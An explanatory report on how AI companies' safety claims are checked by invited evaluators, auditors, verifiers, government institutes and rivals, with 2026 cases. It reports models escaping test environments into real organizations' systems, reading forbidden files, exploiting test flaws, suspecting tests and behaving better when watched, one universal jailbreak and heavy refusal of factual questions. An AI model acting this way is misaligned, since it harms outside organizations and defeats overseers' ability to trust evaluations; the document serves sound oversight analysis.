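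METR then tested Mythos 5.1 before release and concluded that it was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic said in the summary of its card that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment. The findings did agree, but METR had only ten business days with the model and ran three evaluations. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also said it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any threshold. Anthropic printed these limits in full, but 35 pages after the end of the summary. Someone who read only the summary could mistake METR's agreement for independent proof, like a lawyer who took the Phase One team's agreement with TRW that way.

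According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team could also read the private version of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

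| Source of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| Private risk report, August | Just below 2, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from one private indicator | 1.97 |
| METR's main estimate, November | About 2 |
| METR's range, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
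| The same analysis with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

Anthropic also wrote in the private version that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it had some reason to stay below 2 in public. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It also said these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

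Both sides could be right, because whether the threshold was met depends on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR tentatively estimated about 80 percent. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, then AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. That is below 2, but METR's estimates are uncertain by much more than 0.2. The more serious problem is that Anthropic expressed its doubt in private and left it out of the public sentence, as Livermore did when it softened Roy Woodruff's draft on the X-ray laser.

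Self-interest is not an obvious explanation. Brinsa points out that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI's growing role in building AI his first concern and urged the industry to slow down. A company trying to hide the trend would probably not have drawn attention to it. Still, crossing its own threshold would have been awkward for Anthropic in a way that a general warning was not.

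Outsiders cannot settle the question from what the two organizations published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but commercial secrecy here limits outside review much as classification did for missile software.

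The staff's own impressions are not much help either. In April 2026 Anthropic's technical employees reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that overall progress had less than doubled. METR suspects the employees overestimated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* challenges the company's estimate of overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, but Redwood's researcher thought a 40-fold gain in labor would far more than double it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the amount of code Anthropic's staff were adding that AI had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, but noted that colleagues disagreed.

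In November 2026 Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objected strongly because METR had published its estimate only days earlier.

### Incidents and who found them

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. Nine days later, its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. An outside contractor had built the tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected the tests to the internet.

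The first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August because it was gathering records to share with METR, an outside group that had not yet read them. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic's cases support this argument, since nobody had noticed the break-ins for months. OpenAI's case is less clear, because Hugging Face's own security team had spotted suspicious activity and could have gone public.

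*Fortune* reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. A company that wanted only to protect its image would not have published so many. But disclosure can come late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to the magazine *Information Age*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable."

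The system cards also contain plenty of bad news. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models, and that the model had exploited a flaw during an outside partner's test to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released three weeks later, reports that when Opus 5.5 worked as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

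Two errors, however, made the evidence look somewhat better than it was. One was the miscounted survey answer. The other was in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which the company corrected three days after publication to make clear that testers had attacked one key part of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Two small errors in many hundreds of pages are too few to show a bias, and Anthropic itself published the correction.

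### When an outside body tests the same model

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users or helping them with misuse, was low and similar to that of an earlier model. Two months later, the UK institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken actions outside a test that affected real people and organizations. The test asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the model took such actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

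The two tests measured different things. Anthropic used an automated audit covering many kinds of behavior, while the institute gave the model a hacking task with its cyber safeguards off and a real internet connection. The institute left the connection on deliberately, as was its normal practice, but has since stopped doing so. A 21 percent rate in those conditions does not mean that a fifth of ordinary conversations with the model go wrong, but Anthropic's general finding of "low" would not have led anyone to expect it.

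In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In November, it published results for Mythos 5.2 from a test in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported an improvement. According to *Help Net Security*, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had described favorably in June, did so in 39 percent.

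The drop from 39 to 3.1 percent might be partly because the model suspected it was being tested. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which made its behavior in real use harder to predict. The UK institute tested a pre-release version and found that it considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. The institute published this result in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026, a few weeks after Mythos 5.2 came out. It ran its own scenarios, so its figure cannot be used to correct Anthropic's 3.1 percent. But a model that behaves well because it suspects a test could produce the same low number as one that has really improved. Weapons testers never had this problem, because a vehicle like the Bradley could not detect a test and behave differently.

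The outside result was worse in the hacking case and roughly equal on research speed, and it supported Anthropic on test awareness. There are too few pairs, and their methods differ too much, to calculate a ratio like the one Cochrane found for drug trials. Nearly all the detailed pairs also come from Anthropic, which published more of this material than its rivals, so they are a poor guide to the whole industry.

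### Less time, fewer teams and revised promises

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had been given six months for GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation can save time on known tests, but it is less helpful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

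In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing its model card, Google's name for a system card. Google said that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow. People were therefore using the model before they could read the card.

OpenAI also dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured at the time of the promise. The team's two leaders had just left, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. The team did long-term research on controlling future systems and was not the main group testing new releases, so its dissolution is better evidence about the company's priorities than about the accuracy of its test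 results.

The companies have also changed their rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision allowing it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. In February 2026, according to *Time*, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors went ahead.

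Anthropic's August 2026 changes concerned its models more directly, because it revised its threshold for automated research just as its own figures approached a doubling. A company may have good reasons to revise a rule written before anyone understood the technology, and METR's arguments about measurement show how hard this one is to apply. But the company that would be burdened by crossing a threshold is also free to move it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses, and to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model even if it technically stays below one. If he is right, the thresholds are better read as a guide to what executives worry about than as binding limits.

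Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company released a model because its safeguards improved or because it was under commercial pressure. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability. Less than three months later it released a model of the same class to the public, with new safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In that time the company may have solved the problem or become more willing to accept the risk.

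### The companies' case

The main argument for in-house evaluation is that the companies have the models, the computers and most of the experts. Even Freedman and Hadfield, who want outside verification, acknowledge that the companies have most of the expertise. An outsider would find it difficult to search 481 million test records or to test a model every few days while it is still in training.

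OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. Few organizations outside the major AI companies had the equipment to find out, so OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outside evaluators to criticize its methods and results. It changed the final procedure in response and explained which recommendations it had rejected. This division of the work was sensible, but the critics still depended on OpenAI to run the experiments honestly.

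Speed is another advantage. Anthropic searched its records and reported three incidents in nine days, while the Pentagon's investigators spent nine months on the missile-defense study. But the quick search missed an incident, so the company also needed the slower one.

A company can also fix the problems it finds. Anthropic's researchers can change a model's training, replace its monitor or tighten its sandbox within weeks. An outside body can only recommend such changes, and the Air Force's treatment of Sandia's retrofit proposals shows how long a recommendation can go without being acted on. But companies don't always find the faults in their own protections. In October 2026 METR reported that outside reviewers had found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents.

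OpenAI supports outside testing and says it never makes payment depend on the result. But its published contract terms require evaluators to get its written approval before they publish their research. The company says it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy, and it has approved several detailed reports, including METR's on GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that the GPT-5 evaluators relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions to make sure their own measurements were not misleading.

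## Outside checks on AI companies

METR could examine the pace of Anthropic's research because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could read. Most outside checks on AI companies still depend on the company's permission. The table compares five arrangements. Auditors and licensed verifiers exist mainly as proposals, so their rows describe what supporters want.

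| Checker | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What the checker sees | Who may publish | After a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators a company invites | The company, or the evaluator's donors | Mostly the company | The model, sometimes its reasoning and internal documents | The evaluator, often only with the company's approval | The company decides |
| Professional auditors | The company | The auditor, using an agreed standard | Internal records, logs and staff | The auditor, in a summary | The company's board has to respond |
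| Licensed private verifiers | The company | The verifier, to meet goals set by government | Whatever the law or license provides | The verifier reports to officials | The company may lose a certificate or legal protection |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute and the company, by agreement | Early models, sometimes without safeguards | The institute, within the agreement | The company decides, unless officials use other powers |
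| Rival companies | Each tester | The tester | Released models, with some safeguards relaxed | Each tester | The company decides |

### Evaluators a company invites

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI companies. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members use outside evaluators. An evaluator can confirm a company's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. It can also run tests of its own design, or lend expertise the company lacks, for example in biological weapons. Lending expertise is barely a check, because the evaluator is helping to build the company's own test.

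The companies choose when to bring outsiders in and how deeply to involve them. The Forum recommends giving an evaluator only the information necessary. That helps prevent leaks, but someone looking for an unexpected problem cannot know in advance which documents will reveal it. The Forum listed the question of who should pay among the matters that needed more work. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

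OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) deals mostly with how to get a valid result. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. The computing budget matters too. In a hacking test, the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and the model's performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. Testing only with the smaller budget would have made the model look safer than it was.

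OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least one test of dangerous abilities through Codex, its own tool for working with the model. This advice seems sound, and it works against the company's immediate interest, because a cruder tool would tend to make the model look less dangerous.

Outside evaluators can also find that a model is less capable than it first appeared. METR initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. After human reviewers threw out runs in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might stop its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52 percent of the samples its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. Apollo could see this because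 OpenAI has given both evaluators access to its models' written reasoning since GPT-5.

This guidance does not cover payment, publication rights or OpenAI's own duties after a bad result. OpenAI's published contract terms, described in the previous section, require evaluators to get the company's approval before they publish. The arrangement most resembles the Phase One team's review of TRW's missile software, in which capable scientists worked with a scope and data that others had chosen.

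### Professional auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a financial audit. The auditor would check a company's safety claims using confidential evidence and judge its practices against outside standards. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Several of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain work if these audits became common. The AI Underwriting Company also helps fund AVERI, according to Fortune (2026).

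Brundage and his colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. An auditor might clear a public chatbot while employees use a stronger model with fewer safeguards. The company might also change a filter or connect the chatbot to a new tool the week after the audit, so they want findings to expire automatically when the conditions they were based on change.

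They define four levels of assurance. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Tests of the model and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Safety documents, decision records, sample logs and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
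| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, and authority to examine anything of concern | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | New methods of evasion and compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at level 1. At that level, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, so a company that is hiding something could still get a good result. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI (the most capable systems) and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 4 is not yet feasible.

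Their independence rules borrow from finance. A lead auditor could not own stock in the company, and payment could not depend on the findings. Auditors would also have to wait before joining a company they had audited, and company staff would have to wait before auditing their former employer. An audit firm should avoid relying heavily on any one client, but that is difficult in an industry this small. Financial rules often treat a firm as too dependent on a client that provides 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An AI audit firm that earned equal fees from only six companies would get about 17 percent from each.

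The paper concedes that an auditor may still soften a report to win next year's contract. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 toward ways of paying auditors that do not make them directly dependent on the companies they audit.

A company could correct factual errors in a draft, and might fix a problem before the auditor published. Its board and executives would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion from the refusal. MIT's investigation of the missile-software study had no such rule and stopped when the Missile Defense Agency withheld the documents.

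The closest historical case is the Aerospace Corporation, which sold no missiles but still needed the Air Force's business. Firms that audit AI companies would have more clients, though perhaps not many more.

### The auditors in the White House accord

Six companies have now promised to hire auditors. On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

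1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

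The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

On December 3, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire "an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

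The companies write the standards that auditors may have to apply, and they can hire the auditors a month before those standards are due. An auditor could then find that every control worked as designed without judging whether the controls were strict enough, just as a missile can meet its specification without being safe. A strong auditor might insist on judging strictness too, but the accord leaves that to the contract.

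In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define a qualified auditor, independence or a conflict of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could apparently also assess them. She wants assessors to disclose their business ties before they start, and to report what they left out as well as what they found. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in strict rules about who may do them. Her criticism is still persuasive, because two companies could honor the same promise with audits of very different quality.

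The accord does not provide for a public report. A bad result goes to the board committee, which can order repairs but answers to the same company. Separately, the government's AI task force told companies in October to report incidents of misbehavior by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets," in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private verifiers to check whether companies meet them. Companies must buy this oversight, and the verifiers compete for their business. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version that would protect certified companies from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation.

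Supporters of specialized verifiers argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do, and that rules written today will soon be out of date. They say verifiers could revise their tests much faster. An essay in Fortune (2026) compares verifiers to the outsiders who help decide whether an airliner can fly or a company's accounts are sound.

Several legislatures have taken up outside verification of AI companies, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. A California bill that offered legal protection in return for certification failed this year. Virginia is studying the model. Connecticut has gone furthest,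 with a pilot program that allows up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

Supporters want verifiers to check different things. A member of Fathom's staff, in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, describes verification as an independent crash test of the product, not an audit of whether a company kept its promises. The FRONTIER Act's audits of risk management sound closer to the audit. A company can have careful procedures and still have a dangerous model, so a law would need to specify whether a certificate covers the company's procedures or the model itself.

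The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. A strict verifier could lose clients to a lenient one. The government could revoke the lenient one's license, but only if officials knew enough to recognize a weak test, and the proposal assumes they don't. The same problem arose in the 1962 Bell Report.

Licensed verifiers are most like the federally funded research centers, private bodies whose independence depends on government rules. Pentagon officials relied on those rules when they accepted Lincoln Laboratory's scientists as independent reviewers of a program that was paying the laboratory.

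### Insurance as an alternative

The institute would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, while a verifier might lose only its reputation. Insurers could also hire the evaluators, who would then no longer depend directly on the companies.

The Institute for Law & AI gives fire insurance as an example. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but its owner gets no reward for that. An insurer that covers the whole street benefits from the protection to every house, so it has more reason than any single owner to pay for fire safety.

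The comparison works only if the insurer can see the hazard. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers often cannot tell which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still did not develop a good way to check their customers' defenses. But CSIS was describing businesses that use AI. A law could force the few companies that develop frontier models to show insurers more. Meanwhile, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Tech Policy Press.

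The size of the possible losses is a harder problem. Private insurance for a nuclear plant in 1957 would have covered less than 1 percent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case, so insurers had little financial reason to distinguish a large accident from a catastrophe. The government had to cover part of the difference, and an AI insurance law might need similar government backing for the largest risks. Insurance therefore seems better suited to common, moderate harms than to the rare disasters that worry safety researchers most.

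Insurers and auditors might not have to wait for a law. Brundage told Fortune that large businesses might demand audits before they buy AI models.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models at public expense. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Neither can order a company to hand over an unreleased model or delay its release. They depend on agreements with the companies and on the companies' interest in staying on good terms with governments.

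An institute can still find serious weaknesses. OpenAI reported that the UK institute found a single attack that got around GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request in a set OpenAI had supplied. The testers built their own harness to reuse the attack automatically. Because OpenAI chose the requests, the result does not show how well the attack would work on others.

CAISI needs no such agreement to test models that anyone can download. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. That September, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be right, but it also suited the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad.

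In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets US companies offer national security agencies access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The order also provides for classified tests, according to a summary of AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an unofficial copy of the order. Secrecy is reasonable for tests involving weapons, but it limits who can check the results.

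Other parts of the government had much more power. *Lawfare* reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to *The Information*. The government can therefore force a company to withdraw a model without first publishing a standard for what counts as a bad result.

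The institutes most resemble the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The AEC allowed construction of the Michigan breeder reactor despite the committee's reservations. Like that committee, CAISI is also part of a government body that promotes the industry it evaluates.

### Companies that test a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other's tests, and both published their findings that August.

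Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, sometimes giving detailed help with simulated requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not have.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with those instructions, but were easier to trick into breaking their rules than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, which reduced false statements but also made the models less useful. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up.

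Neither company used the exercise mainly to embarrass the other. Anthropic's praise for o3 is especially credible because it favored a competitor. But the tests came too late to affect the release of any of these models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results appeared. Each company had also developed its tests largely on its own models, so the other company's models might score better or worse for reasons that had little to do with safety.

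The exchange most resembles peer review between Livermore and Los Alamos, but was much shallower. A Livermore team can study the secret test history of a Los Alamos warhead, and no funding depends on its findings. OpenAI and Anthropic saw little of each other's internal evidence and compete for the same customers. That summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of service, but said it would still allow safety testing.

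In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues mentioned this exchange as a promising development and gave no other example of rivals testing each other. It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated it.

### Nuclear laboratories that test AI and build it

AI companies need help from the weapons laboratories to test whether their models give dangerous answers about nuclear weapons. Much of what makes such an answer dangerous is classified, so a company's own staff may be unable to tell a harmless physics lesson from a useful design detail. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, began working with Anthropic on this problem in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had developed a filter that distinguished dangerous from harmless conversations about nuclear topics with 96 percent accuracy in early tests.

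In 2024, Los Alamos agreed to work with OpenAI to study how the company's models might help people do laboratory biology. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. Within a few months, Los Alamos had become both an evaluator and a user of OpenAI's technology.

The weapons laboratories now also build AI systems. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a national program to create the world's most powerful scientific platform. The program has 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects in fields such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, and *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath,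 2026) puts the whole program at $5 billion.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies contributing tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). NIST, CAISI's parent agency, joined the program in August through two other centers, which work on manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

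A laboratory that relies on a company's tools for its research may be reluctant to report that the company's model is dangerous. The laboratory may also learn information from confidential tests that would help it build its own systems. The most similar case is Ramo-Wooldridge, which advised the Air Force on other firms' missile parts in the 1950s while wanting to make hardware itself. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratories do not sell chatbots and the Genesis projects are mostly scientific.

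The general rule for research centers applies to all three weapons laboratories. It bans conflicts of interest and the use of privileged information to compete, which covers the misuse of a company's secrets fairly well. It is less useful against dependence on a company's gifts, because the Energy Department, as sponsor, would judge the problem, and the department runs the Genesis Mission and wants it to succeed.

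### What California, New York and the European Union require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though a company can comply by reporting that none were. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risks. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required yearly audits.

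New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law and also requires disclosure but not outside audits. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. A writer from Fathom complains in the Washington Examiner that these laws, and a similar one in Illinois, still let companies assess their own safety. Fathom wants legislatures to adopt its alternative, but its description is fair about outside assessment.

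The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Most large developers have signed a code of practice that sets out one way to comply, though Meta refused. Under the code, qualified independent evaluators must test a model for each serious risk, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip the outside test if the model is no more dangerous in that respect than one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched properly and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exception gives the company some room for judgment, and the second could apply often while there are so few evaluators.

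The European Commission has also been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.
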